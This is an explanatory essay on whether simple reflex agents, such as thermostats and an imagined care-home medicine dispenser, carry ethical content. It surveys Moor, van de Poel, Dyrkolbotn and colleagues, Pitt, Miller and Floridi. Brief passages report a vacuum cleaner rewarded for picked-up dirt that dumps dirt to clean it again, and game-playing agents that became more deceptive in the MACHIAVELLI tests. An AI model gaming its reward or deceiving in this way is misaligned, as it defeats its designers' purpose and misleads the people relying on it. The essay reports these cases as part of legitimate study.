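# Whether minimal rule-based agents can carry ethical content

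## What a minimal rule-based agent is and what ethical content could mean

A simple reflex agent is a system that responds by fixed rules only to its current sensor input. A thermostat that switches the heating on in a cold room is the usual example, and a mousetrap is another. Computer scientists study such systems as the simplest kind of artificial agent. People often build moral concerns into very simple devices, such as a saw that stops when it touches skin or a cash machine with a daily limit. These systems interest philosophers because it is not obvious whether the ethics then belongs in any sense to the device or only to the people who made it.

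There are four competing answers to whether a minimal rule-based agent can carry ethical content. The first is that a simple rule carries the values its designer put there. The second is that moral conduct is enough, whatever produces it. The third is more demanding and requires predicted consequences or stated principles. The fourth is the most demanding and requires an agent that acts for reasons. The disagreement is partly substantive and partly a result of people using the words "agent" and "ethical" differently.

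### From percepts to actions

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig apply the word "agent" to anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as motors, valves or a screen. They offer the word as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. A pocket calculator fits the definition, though they add that calling it an agent hardly helps anyone understand it. Wooldridge, in a different chapter also called *Intelligent Agents*, reports that the field has no agreed definition, beyond a consensus that autonomy is central. So calling something an agent in computer science doesn't imply that it has a mind.

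A percept is what the agent's sensors deliver at one moment. The agent function maps every possible history of percepts to an action. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, *Intelligent Agents* (2010), write it as

f: P* → A

where P is the set of percepts, P* the set of all finite sequences of them, and A the set of actions. Another common name for such a complete mapping is a policy. The function fixes behaviour and leaves the machinery open: two systems with the same f act alike in every possible history, whatever they are made of. Russell and Norvig therefore keep the agent function apart from the agent program, which is the concrete thing that runs on some physical device and produces the behaviour.

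In a simple reflex agent only the latest percept counts. There is a function

g: P → A

such that f(p₁, …, pₜ) = g(pₜ) for every history. A policy of this kind is memoryless. The textbook program for it has three steps. It turns the raw percept into a short description of the situation, finds the first rule whose condition matches that description, and returns the rule's action. The rules are condition–action rules, of the form "if the car in front is braking, start braking". Russell and Norvig warn that talk of "rules" and "matching" is only a way of describing what happens, since a handful of logic gates can do the same job with no list of rules anywhere inside.

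A policy that ignores past percepts takes much less space to write out. A lookup table that lists an action for every history of up to T percepts needs |P| + |P|² + … + |P|ᵀ entries, where |P| is the number of possible percepts. Russell and Norvig's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, so it has four possible percepts. It sucks if the square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. A table over histories grows roughly as 4ᵀ, while the reflex version needs only four entries and can be written in three short lines of code.

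Two variations stay close to this minimum. The first adds chance but no memory. Here g maps each percept to a probability distribution over actions, and the agent draws its action from that distribution. If the vacuum cleaner loses its location sensor, it has only the percepts "dirty" and "clean", and any fixed response to "clean" can leave it stuck. If it always moves left, for example, it never leaves a clean left-hand square. Choosing left or right by coin flip gets it to the other square in two steps on average.

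The other variation adds a stored state. Poole and Mackworth, in *Agents and Environments*, a section of a rival textbook, point out that no agent can consult its whole history. It has its current percept and whatever it has kept. They describe the keeping with two functions, which in the notation used above (S being the set of possible memory states) are

remember: S × P → S  
command: S × P → A

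At each moment the agent issues command(sₜ, pₜ) and moves to the new state remember(sₜ, pₜ). The members of S are called "belief states", but in a very thin sense that includes a counter marking the agent's place in a fixed list of instructions. If S has only one member, there is nothing to remember, and the command function reduces to g. The smallest step up from a reflex agent is therefore an agent with two possible memory states, or one stored bit, which is enough for it to respond differently to the same percept on two occasions.

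### The thermostat and its more elaborate relatives

Wooldridge describes a thermostat's whole decision procedure with two rules. If it is too cold, the thermostat turns the heating on, and if the temperature is OK, it turns the heating off. On that description, the thermostat is a simple reflex agent with two percepts and two actions.

Whether a device has memory depends partly on where one draws its boundary, as real thermostats show. A problem in AIMA Exercises' *Intelligent Agents*, the online companion to Russell and Norvig's book, describes a thermostat that turns a furnace on at three degrees below the setting and off at three degrees above, and asks which class of agent it belongs to. Between the two thresholds, the furnace may be on or off depending on which threshold the room crossed last, so a bit must be stored somewhere. If "leave things as they are" counts as one of the thermostat's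 actions, the furnace stores the bit and the thermostat is still a pure reflex agent. If the thermostat has to send a continuous on or off signal, it must store the bit itself. Neither description is wrong, but Poole and Mackworth use the second in *Agent Design Space*, where a thermostat may have two belief states, off and heating.

Russell and Norvig name four basic kinds of agent program, of which the simple reflex agent is the least complex. A model-based reflex agent also works by condition–action rules, but it applies them to an internal state that tracks parts of the world it can't currently see. To keep that state up to date, it needs a model of how the world changes by itself and how the agent's own actions change it. A goal-based agent also has a description of the situations it should bring about, and it uses the model to pick actions that lead to them. A utility-based agent replaces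 the yes-or-no goal with a score, so it can trade speed against safety or weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one.

The main division in this series is between agents without goals and agents with them. A reflex driver brakes when brake lights appear. A goal-based driver could work out that the car ahead will slow down, and that only braking will avoid a collision. Both drivers brake, but only the goal-based design represents what will happen if the agent takes a given action. When conditions change, for example when it starts to rain, the goal-based driver can revise one piece of knowledge about its brakes and all the relevant behaviour changes with it, whereas someone would have to rewrite many of the reflex driver's rules.

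An agent of any of the other four classes can be made into a learning agent, the fifth class, by adding a learning component. This component changes the part of the agent that chooses actions, using feedback from a critic that applies a fixed standard. The standard has to come from outside the agent because, as Russell and Norvig observe, a chess program may receive the percept that it has checkmated its opponent, but nothing in that percept indicates that this is good. Learning does not determine which of the other classes the trained agent belongs to. For example, an agent that acquired its reflexes by training and then stopped learning is a simple reflex agent.

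### Following rules and being a reflex agent

A rule-based agent is not necessarily a reflex agent. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots are about as rule-based as an agent can be, yet the philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), describes them as designed to consult ethical guidelines before they act. Three laws govern them. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The Second requires obedience to human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires self-protection unless that conflicts with either of the others.

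Asimov's robots are not reflex agents, though. To apply the First Law, a robot must work out, for each possible action, including doing nothing, whether some human would be worse off as a result. Sensors alone can't tell it this, so it has to predict, using a model of bodies, objects and other people's plans. The law can be stated in one sentence, but following it may require the most complex agent design Russell and Norvig describe. Moor points out that, taken literally, the law might oblige a household robot to travel the world preventing harm, or to interfere with its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk.

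A reflex agent also need not contain written rules or be small. A mousetrap is a reflex agent with only a spring and a catch. Russell and Norvig imagine an automated taxi with a camera that delivers frames of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel. A table with one action for each possible single frame would be memoryless, but the number of its rows would have more than two million digits.

"Rule-based" describes how a policy is stated, "reflex" describes what the action depends on, and "minimal" describes how small the policy is. A minimal rule-based agent, as meant here, has all three properties. It has a few condition–action rules, each with a condition that the present percept settles. "Do not dispense while the allergy flag is up" is such a rule, but "Do not harm the patient" is not, because following it requires predicting harm. However, somebody may have written the allergy rule because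 they predicted that harm, in which case the prediction was made during design.

### A medicine dispenser

Suppose a care home installs an automatic medicine dispenser at each bedside. It has three yes/no inputs: whether a dose is due, whether there is an allergy flag against the medicine, and whether the patient refuses it. Its rules run in this order, and the first one that matches decides:

1. If there is an allergy flag, lock and call a nurse.
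2. If a dose is due and the patient refuses, hold the dose and call a nurse.
3. If a dose is due, dispense.
4. Otherwise, do nothing.

Three yes/no inputs give eight percepts, so the complete policy fits in eight rows.

| Dose due | Allergy flag | Patient refuses | Action | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Lock, call a nurse | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Lock, call a nurse | 1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Hold the dose, call a nurse | 2 |
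| Yes | No | No | Dispense | 3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Lock, call a nurse | 1 |
| No | Yes | No | Lock, call a nurse | 1 |
| No | No | Yes | Do nothing | 4 |
| No | No | No | Do nothing | 4 |

The order of the rules matters. If the second and third are swapped, the refusal rule never fires, because every case it covers has already gone to "dispense". If the third rule moves to the top, the machine dispenses in all four rows where a dose is due, including two with an allergy flag. Anyone reading the list would say that it ranks safety above consent, and consent above dispensing on time. Yet no single rule contains that ranking, and three circuits with no order among them produce the same table: one locks if there is a flag; one holds if a dose is due, there is no flag and the patient refuses; and one dispenses if a dose is due, there is no flag and the patient doesn't refuse. If the ranking of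 safety over consent is part of the machine's ethical content, then that content belongs either to the table, and so to every device that realises it, or to one way of writing the table down.

With eight percepts and four actions, this hardware has 4⁸, or 65,536, possible deterministic policies. One of them dispenses only to patients who have an allergy flag. A device running that policy would be exactly as simple as the original and belong to the same class of agent. Any ethical difference between the two must therefore lie in which action is assigned to each percept, how those assignments were made, or what happens when the device runs.

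The dispenser's inputs depend on other people's memory and judgement. "Dose due" comes from the home's medication schedule, and somebody has to know when the last dose was given. The allergy flag comes from a patient record that a doctor or pharmacist filled in, perhaps years earlier. The dispenser has no memory of its own and receives each input as a single bit. If the timer were put inside the casing, the device would acquire a stored state, as with the thermostat.

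### Four senses of "ethical content"

Someone who calls the dispenser "ethical", or calls its refusal rule a moral rule, might mean any of several things.

The weakest claim is that the machine's effects matter morally. Patients get the medicine they need, and patients with an allergy don't get the medicine that would hurt them. This claim requires only that the effects occur, so it would be true even if the wiring had come about by accident. It is also true of things nobody would call agents, such as a loose roof tile that falls onto a busy pavement.

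A stronger claim is that someone deliberately built values into the machine. The refusal rule is there because its makers thought a competent adult may decline treatment. This claim depends on the device's history, so it stays true even when a broken sensor spoils the effects. Poole and Mackworth say in *Agents Situated in Environments* that a thermostat has preferences embedded in it, such as keeping the room pleasant, though it arguably does not know that these are its preferences. They add that an agent's preferences are often those of its designer. Russell and Norvig make a similar point about rationality. Their reflex vacuum cleaner can be perfectly rational, meaning that no other agent would be expected to score higher, and still have "no idea what its utility function is". The designer chooses the measure of success, which is not part of the machine. If each movement loses a point,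 the same rules score badly because the machine keeps moving between two clean squares.

Designers can also build in something other than what they meant. In Russell and Norvig's example, a designer who wants a clean floor rewards a vacuum cleaner for the amount of dirt it picks up. A rational agent can then do best by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. So "the values built into" a device can mean either what the designer wanted or what the rules in fact favour.

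Another claim is that the agent represents moral matters, meaning that something inside it stands for harm, consent or a principle, and the agent uses this to decide what to do. Asimov's robots would qualify, but it is debatable whether the dispenser does. One of its input lines goes high when the patient refuses, so it has a state that at least correlates with refusal. But nothing in the machine marks refusal as a consideration that carries weight, or connects it with consent in any other setting. If the line represents anything, it represents only that the patient is refusing, not that the refusal is a reason to stop.

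The most demanding claim is that the conduct is the agent's own, meaning that we can credit or blame the agent for it. Philosophers use the term "moral worth" for the credit an agent deserves for a right action, as distinct from the action's rightness. A nurse who withholds a drug because the patient has refused it does the right thing and deserves credit for the decision. When the dispenser withholds the dose, the result is the same, but most people would thank the designer or the care home rather than the machine.

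These claims can't be ordered so that each one implies those before it. A conscientious person can act on a principle and achieve nothing, so representation and credit can be present without the effects. A spring-loaded trap can have large effects and an obvious purpose without representing anything.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor's four-part classification of machines is the best known along these lines. He had already set it out in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007).

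An ethical impact agent is one whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples are a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, typically safety or security, built into its design. Aircraft have devices that warn the pilot when the ground is near, and cash machines check the balance before they pay out. Moor calls these "designed reflexes". An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. It acts on ethical considerations, not merely in accordance with them. The standard example of a full ethical agent is a normal adult human. Like an explicit agent, a full ethical agent makes moral judgements and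 can often justify them, but it also has the features people usually attribute to one another: consciousness, intentionality (having states that are about something) and free will.

Moor's four kinds of agent roughly match the four senses: impact with effects, implicit with values built in, explicit with representation, and full with credit and blame. On this matching, the dispenser is an implicit ethical agent. The match is only rough because Moor classifies agents, while the four senses classify claims about them. He allows one machine to be of several kinds at once, and the dispenser is plainly an impact agent as well. His categories also have bad counterparts. He counts a computer that a virus has turned into a source of spam as an implicit unethical agent with a built-in vice. "Ethical content" therefore has to cover bad built-in values as well as good ones.

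The pairing is least exact for implicit and explicit agents. Moor concedes in the 2007 paper that the difference between them may sometimes be only a matter of degree. He also writes there that an explicit agent will have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them. A large enough lookup table could act as if it had principles without containing any, and it would not have ethical content in the sense that requires representation. In the corresponding sentence of the 2009 version, he drops this qualification and requires the principles themselves. Moor also requires more of an explicit agent than representation. A device might have an internal state that stands for a patient's refusal and still be unable to resolve a conflict between two principles.

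Moor's highest category is the full ethical agent, whose defining features include consciousness and free will. In the remaining sense of ethical content, what matters is whether an agent can appropriately be given credit or blame. The two coincide only if credit and blame require consciousness and free will, which is disputed. For machines short of full agency, Moor suggests a thinner notion of responsibility, in which people could hold them causally responsible for what they do and repair them.

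Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues against Moor that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. This is false in Russell and Norvig's sense of "agent", which covers anything with sensors and actuators. The objection has force only if "agent" means something closer to what moral philosophers mean by it, namely a subject whose behaviour counts as its own doing. In that sense, a thermostat is not an ethical agent of any grade, though it may still have effects that matter and a purpose that someone gave it.

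Each of the four positions uses "ethical content" in a different sense. For those who hold that simple rules carry the values designed into them, it means those values, and the dispenser needs only its table and a true account of why the table is as it is. Those who ask for predicted consequences or stated principles mean moral matters that the agent itself represents. Those who ask for an agent that acts for reasons mean conduct that is to the agent's credit or discredit. The view that moral conduct is enough is harder to place. Its defenders start from effects and observable behaviour, but they also claim that a system that behaves in the right way is thereby a moral agent of some sort. They therefore grant such a system part of what those who require acting for reasons want to reserve for subjects.

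Separating these meanings of "ethical content" removes much of the apparent conflict. Someone can hold that the refusal rule expresses respect for consent, because its designers put it there for that purpose, and also that the dispenser deserves no credit for following it. People can still disagree about whether built-in values are enough for ethics or the machine must also represent what is at stake, and about whether good conduct alone can make an agent appropriate to credit or blame.

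## The view that simple rules carry the values designed into them

On the view that simple rules carry the values designed into them, the dispenser's refusal rule has ethical content because its designers put it there for the sake of consent. Moor comes close to this view when he writes that cash machines and cockpit warnings have "a kind of built in virtue". A cash machine gets its virtue from its program and hardware rather than from habit, as an honest bank clerk does. It shows that virtue only in what Moor calls "automatic ethical actions for fixed situations", a phrase that nearly defines a condition–action rule with a moral purpose.

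On this view, even a kettle can carry values designed into it. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, use the example of a kettle with a circuit-breaker that cuts the power when the kettle draws too much current. People disagree about whether this safety is a value in the kettle or only a fact about the engineers, though Formosa and Ryan point out that nobody disputes that engineers should build safe and reliable machines.

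### When an artefact embodies a value

The philosophers of technology Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes hold that an artefact embodies a value if its designers made it for the sake of that value and its proper use serves the value because they designed it to. Their main example, which Miller quotes at length in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, is a sea dike. A dike's function is to protect people from flooding, which is hard to separate from the value of safety. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody killing, because its designers made it for cutting bread. A badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody the value its designers intended, because it doesn't help the patient.

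In 2020 van de Poel extended the account to AI systems and distinguished three kinds of value. Intended values are those the designers aimed for. Embodied values are intended values that proper use of the artefact would bring about. Realised values are those that actual use brings about. He needs the second category because neither intentions nor results are enough on their own to judge an artefact. The bad pacemaker would count as a success if only intentions mattered. If only results mattered, one freak accident would show that a car was unsafe, and nobody could assess a machine before it was used.

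Here is how the value of consent fares in four versions of the medicine dispenser.

| Case | Intended | Embodied | Realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules as listed, proper use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules 2 and 3 swapped by mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Rules as listed, but staff have taped over the refusal button | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same eight-row table, produced by a wiring accident | No | No | Yes |

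The dispenser with swapped rules is analogous to the bad pacemaker. Its refusal rule is still in the list and shows what the designer wanted, but it never fires. So writing a moral rule into a machine gives the machine the corresponding value only if the rule also controls what the machine does.

The wiring accident is more controversial. If designers' intentions matter, two dispensers could have identical circuits and behavior, yet only the one designed to respect consent would embody that value. This sounds odd, though a perfect counterfeit banknote also differs from a real one only in its history. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) report in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* that some philosophers reject the condition about intentions and think it is enough if the design makes it likely that the effects will fit the value. Van de Poel discusses a hard case for his view, a recommender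 system that keeps pushing its users into filter bubbles, though nobody intended this. He says that such a system fails to embody certain good values, not that it embodies bad ones, and that its designers have a duty to redesign it once the pattern is clear. This description seems rather generous, because the system keeps doing the same harm.

The speed bump is the best known of the French sociologist Bruno Latour's examples of artefacts with moral effects. A driver who might have slowed down for the sake of students on campus now slows down to protect the car's suspension. The bump passes both of van de Poel and Kroes's tests, since planners install it for safety and it does make the road safer. It embodies safety even if no driver who crosses it cares about safety. Latour also wrote about a hydraulic door-closer so stiff that small children and old people couldn't get through the door unaided.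 Presumably nobody had meant to exclude them, so on van de Poel's account the door-closer doesn't embody exclusion as a value, while on the critics' account it probably does.

A speed bump has no sensors and chooses nothing, so an artefact can embody a value without being an agent, even in the computer scientist's sense. A defender of built-in values can accept this and still point out that the dispenser treats different cases differently in a way the bump can't. A speed bump jolts a fast car harder than a slow one, but it can't let an ambulance through. The dispenser's table puts safety ahead of consent when there is an allergy flag, as its designers wanted.

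### Operational and functional morality

In *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen classify machines by their autonomy, or how far they act without people directing them, and their sensitivity to values, or how far they respond to the morally relevant features of a situation. A machine low on both, such as a gun with a childproof safety catch, has what they call operational morality, meaning that its designers and users control whatever moral significance it has. A machine with functional morality can itself assess and respond to moral considerations to some degree. Responsible moral agents are high on both axes.

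A system can be high on one axis and low on the other. An autopilot flies for hours by itself but has very little sensitivity to values, while a program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas may be quite sensitive to values but has no power to act. The dispenser ranks somewhat higher than the safety catch on both axes. It works at night with nobody in the room, and it responds to refusals and allergies, though it represents each as a single bit. But its designers fixed every response in advance, so its morality is still operational.

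Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, adopt this scheme and ask how the two axes relate in a given machine. We might expect a machine to behave well because its designers have restricted its autonomy, or we might rely on its autonomy to produce good behaviour. Their account of the first case is the clearest available description of a reflex agent with built-in values.

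### Lacking the ability to break the rule

According to Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, an agent meets an expectation implicitly if it can't violate it. They use "ethical" to refer to whatever concrete expectations people have of the machine, not to a moral theory programmed into it. To show that a machine is implicitly ethical, one therefore has to show that there is something it can't do. Designers usually make a machine implicitly ethical by removing the unethical actions from its options. A machine can also be implicitly ethical because it has no choices, or none that matter morally.

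The first example is a toaster that electrocutes someone who presses the "on" button. The toaster has malfunctioned, and nobody would accuse it of attempted murder. The same would be true of a future toaster that gave its owner clever advice about diet. However autonomous the machine is in other respects, its autonomy plays no part in keeping the user safe.

Explicit agency has two conditions. First, some theory must identify certain actions as ethical and partly predict what the agent does, better than any other known theory. Second, we must be unable to guarantee that the agent will always choose one of those actions. A learning system whose behaviour fits no ethical theory is autonomous enough to meet the second condition but fails the first. The dispenser fails the second because we can predict exactly what it will do from its table.

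Suppose the manufacturer of a robotic floor cleaner can't guarantee that it will never push a toddler down the stairs. The manufacturer could sell it as a machine that can't reason about toddlers and require that somebody supervise it. If it then pushes a child, it has done what its program made it do, and any blame goes to the developers or the parents. Alternatively, the manufacturer could build a cleaner that predicts the results of its movements and generally avoids such accidents, still without a guarantee. If that cleaner pushes a child, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think we can ask whether it had a good excuse. But if someone could list every situation the cleaner might meet and prove that it never pushes a toddler in any of them, it would be an implicit agent again.

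Dyrkolbotn and colleagues also state the distinction formally. A is the set of actions open to the machine at a given moment. Gβ contains the actions that people's expectations permit, and Gα contains those that the machine, or in practice its developer, treats as permitted. C contains the actions that would reveal a defect because the manufacturer has promised they won't happen. Two actions may be ethically equivalent by the external standard (x ∼β y) or by the machine's own (x ∼α y). The model assumes that any action equivalent to a permitted one by the external standard is also permitted, and that no permitted action reveals a defect.

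A machine is implicitly ethical at A if:

- all the actions in Gα are equivalent under ∼β;
- A \ Gα = C, so that every action it doesn't treat as permitted would be a defect, and no other action would;
- Gα ⊆ Gβ.

It is explicitly ethical at A if:

- whenever x is in Gα and x ∼β y, y is also in Gα;
- whenever x is in Gβ and x ∼α y, y is also in Gβ;
- at least one action lies outside both Gβ and C, meaning that it is wrong without being a defect.

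No machine can be both at once. In an implicitly ethical machine, every action outside C is in Gα and therefore in Gβ, so every wrong action is also a defect.

When a dose is due, there is no allergy flag and the patient refuses, the dispenser can hold the dose and call the nurse, lock the drawer and call the nurse, dispense the dose, or do nothing. Suppose the care home expects that the machine won't release the dose and that a nurse will come. The first two actions satisfy this equally well, while the last two don't satisfy it. If the manufacturer promises that the dispenser won't take either of the last two actions, then Gα and Gβ both consist of the first two, C consists of the last two, and the dispenser is implicitly ethical.

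The formal version has a flaw, however. If the manufacturer withdraws its promise about doing nothing but leaves the wiring unchanged, doing nothing becomes wrong without being a defect, and the dispenser meets all three conditions for explicit agency. Yet changing the sales contract can't have made the machine able to reason about ethics. The informal conditions avoid this result, because anyone who has read the table can still predict what the machine will do. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues deliberately leave autonomy out of the formal definitions and call the classification "quite preliminary", so it seems best to rely on the informal version.

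Dyrkolbotn and colleagues apply that version to a machine that receives a table of numbers for the possible outcomes and calculates which action has the highest utility. They say that the machine is only implicitly ethical, though many people would call it a small utilitarian, and that this remains so if it infers the numbers itself, as long as the inference involves no autonomy. They compare it to a pocket calculator, which could be said to maximise the utility of correct arithmetic. By contrast, a person who tries to apply utilitarian principles but gets every sum wrong may still be an explicit utilitarian.

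Formosa and Ryan would disagree. They imagine a car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number because that maximises total happiness. They classify it as a very crude explicit agent because it represents an ethical principle and applies it to new situations. Their test is whether the machine contains such a representation, whereas Dyrkolbotn and colleagues ask whether its conduct is open. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues reject the representation test partly because the insides of complex systems are so hard to read. If they are right, a machine can have goals, a model and a utility function and still carry only its designers' values.

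Their own test also has a problem, because it makes explicit agency depend on what observers can predict. A machine could lose its status as an explicit agent when someone worked out how it functions. A nurse whose character was so settled that her colleagues could guarantee she would never override a refusal would, on this test, be no more an explicit agent than the dispenser, yet most people would say that her reliability shows how seriously she takes consent.

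### What a guarantee is worth

The great practical advantage of a minimal agent is that people can guarantee its conduct before they switch it on. An inspector can read all eight rows of the dispenser's table in a minute and confirm that none releases a dose to a patient who refuses or has an allergy flag. No amount of testing could give the same assurance about an explicit agent. According to Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, people can verify at most that such an agent will always take certain considerations into account, because the agent itself then decides how they apply.

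Some of the researchers who want machines to make ethical decisions also value this kind of assurance. In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who build such machines, write that they don't want their machines to be able to act unethically, and that they want the designers and builders to be blamed for any bad behaviour. Adam Poulsen argues in the same paper that care robots should make ethical decisions so that they can adapt to individual patients, but he makes an exception for surgical robots, because a robot that stopped to make ethical decisions during an operation might injure the patient. He holds that good design or implicit agency can provide all the safety that surgery requires.

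The drawback is that a machine that can't break a rule must follow it even when there is a good reason not to. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues mention a self-driving car that could greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident by violating a traffic rule. They also doubt that we could now keep all machines implicit, since regulators would have to stop unpredictable learning algorithms from influencing any ethically important decision. Neither problem is very pressing for a bedside dispenser with four rules.

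### The objection that values belong only to people

The philosopher Joseph Pitt rejects the idea that artefacts have values. As Miller reconstructs his argument, an artefact contains values in a non-trivial sense only if we can identify them by examining it, and we never can. Pitt discusses the low bridges over the Long Island parkways, which the planner Robert Moses is said to have built low to keep out buses and the black passengers who depended on them. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt's argument doesn't depend on it. He says he can find no value in a bridge's blueprint, only its height among many other numbers. He also defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates action, so any value here would belong to Moses rather than the bridge.

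Miller replies to both premises. Values can be present where people fail to notice them, and they are often effective because they go unnoticed. Bars that divide a city bench into separate seats keep homeless people from sleeping there, and most passers-by never think about the bars. But someone who looks carefully can often find the value. Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if certain physical features are necessary for performing that function well, and if nothing else would reasonably justify those features. He thinks Pitt's definition comes close to settling the question in advance, and prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others.

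The dispenser's refusal button fits Miller's principle fairly well, because a machine meant only to deliver medicine on time wouldn't need it. But the care home might have wanted the button to reduce wasted pills or avoid lawsuits, and the circuit would look the same. We can't settle the question with the principle then, and have to ask the designers. Pitt is therefore right that we can't always identify the value by examining the machine. The value may still be there, since we can't identify a banknote's value by examining its paper and ink either.

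Miller's best argument is that artefacts last, and the values in them go on having effects after their designers have left. Suppose new managers take over the care home and care nothing for consent. Until somebody rewires the dispenser, it will still withhold doses from patients who refuse them. If we could speak only of people's values, we would have to say that respect for consent had disappeared from the home, which would leave out the one thing that still protects the patients.

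Swoboda and Lauwaert give Pitt a different answer, which doesn't support the claim that the dispenser carries values. They largely accept his link between values and decisions, but point out that some AI systems make decisions. Such a system can contain a model of morality that ranks its options. They cite results from MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text-based adventure games in which researchers had labelled the harmful actions. One game-playing agent had an "artificial conscience", a language model that scored each available action for immorality and made the agent less likely to choose the worse ones. It behaved better than the same agent without a conscience in ten of thirteen categories of harm, and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. Instructing a language model to be moral improved its behaviour in every category except deception, where it was slightly worse.

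Swoboda and Lauwaert argue that cash machines don't embody honesty because they have no explicit representation of it. They credit this point to Moor, though Moor was willing to speak of built-in virtue. Their own evidence fits poorly with this view. The agents that supposedly embody moral values became slightly more deceptive, while a working cash machine reports the balance correctly every time. They also say elsewhere that a technology isn't neutral if its design gives us good reason to expect effects in line with a value, and a cash machine easily meets that standard. The game results show that adding a model of morality can improve an agent's conduct, but they give no reason to think that a value has to be represented to be built in.

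### The Goodman agent

Moor raises a different problem with what he calls the Goodman agent, which is any program with the millennium bug. To save space, programmers stored only the last two digits of the year, so 2000 looked earlier than 1999. Moor says that such a program could be an ethical impact agent until 2000 and an unethical one afterwards. The name presumably refers to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.

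Suppose the care home's schedule stored only the last two digits of each year. On 1 January 2000, a patient who had taken a pill the day before would appear to have taken it 99 years in the future, and the next dose would never fall due. If a rule can go from helping patients to harming them without any change to its code, its ethical content seems to lie in how the rule fits the world.

One reply is that the rule was bad from the start. The program always gave the wrong answer for the year 00, and people discovered this only when that year arrived. In terms of a lookup table, one row had always contained the wrong action. This is a good reply to Moor's example, and an inspector in 1985 who checked every date would have found the bug.

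But the reply fails in some cases. If the pharmacy switches to a new version of a medicine without the ingredient that caused the allergies, and nobody updates the patient records, the dispenser will still receive the allergy flag and lock the drawer, keeping a harmless medicine from someone who needs it. An inspector could not have found a faulty row in advance, because the same response to the same percept used to be right.

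Van de Poel and Kroes can accept this, since they claimed only that an artefact serves its value under appropriate circumstances. Miller also grants that values in artefacts are relative to a context, and says that a gun floating in outer space is value-neutral. So a defender of built-in values has to accept that the value depends on why people built the device and on the setting in which they use it, and that it is not a physical part of the circuit.

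This also limits the inspector's guarantee to the dispenser locking whenever the flag is up. It doesn't cover whether the flag will still mean that the medicine is dangerous. Van de Poel recommends that people keep monitoring AI systems and redesign them when their effects no longer match the values they were built for. With a reflex agent, people must do all of this work, because the agent can't detect that its rule has stopped serving its purpose.

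## The view that moral conduct is enough, whatever produces it

Someone who watches the medicine dispenser for a month can see that it withholds doses from patients who refuse them, even without knowing who made it or why. The second view of ethical content is based on conduct like this, regardless of its origin. Its best-known form is the theory of "mind-less morality", which Floridi and Sanders (2004) put forward in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* and Floridi (2013) defended at greater length in *The Ethics of Information*. According to this theory, something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. The dispenser fails to meet even this standard, which most moral philosophers would find far too low.

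### Three conditions for agency

Floridi thinks people can't agree on what an agent is because they don't specify their level of abstraction, which is the set of observable features they use to describe a system. Alan Turing specified one in his test for machine intelligence by limiting the judge to a typed conversation.

At a very coarse level, an agent is anything that produces a change in its environment. A human being is then an agent, but so is an earthquake. Floridi and Sanders therefore add three conditions:

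- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without this being a direct response to its environment, so it needs at least two states.
- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Floridi illustrates the conditions with things an observer watches through a video camera for thirty seconds, including a human being named Alice.

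| Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Rock |
| No | No | Yes | None given |
| No | Yes | No | Pendulum |
| No | Yes | Yes | Solar system |
| Yes | No | No | Postbox |
| Yes | No | Yes | Thermostat |
| Yes | Yes | No | Juggernaut |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alice |

Only Alice is an agent at this level. The ratings depend on the observer watching through a camera for thirty seconds. An observer who watched for centuries would rate a rock as interactive, because they would see it erode.

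Like the postbox, the dispenser is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable, because it has no memory states to move between and its four rules never change. Every simple reflex agent fails the same two of the three conditions for the same reasons. A reflex agent that flips a coin, like the vacuum cleaner without a location sensor, might look autonomous to someone watching, but it isn't adaptable because its rule never changes.

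Floridi also discusses a hospital thermostat that monitors the patients' well-being as well as the temperature. At a level where the observer sees its inputs, its state and its output to the heater, he rates it as interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable. Yet the thermostat in the table is rated adaptable. The difference in level may explain this, since a camera doesn't show the rules and an observer could mistake a new response for a new rule, though it is hard to see how thirty seconds of film could show a thermostat learning anything. Neither thermostat counts as an agent, because neither is rated autonomous. Floridi says a future thermostat would be an agent if it were autonomous and could regulate its own criteria for operation.

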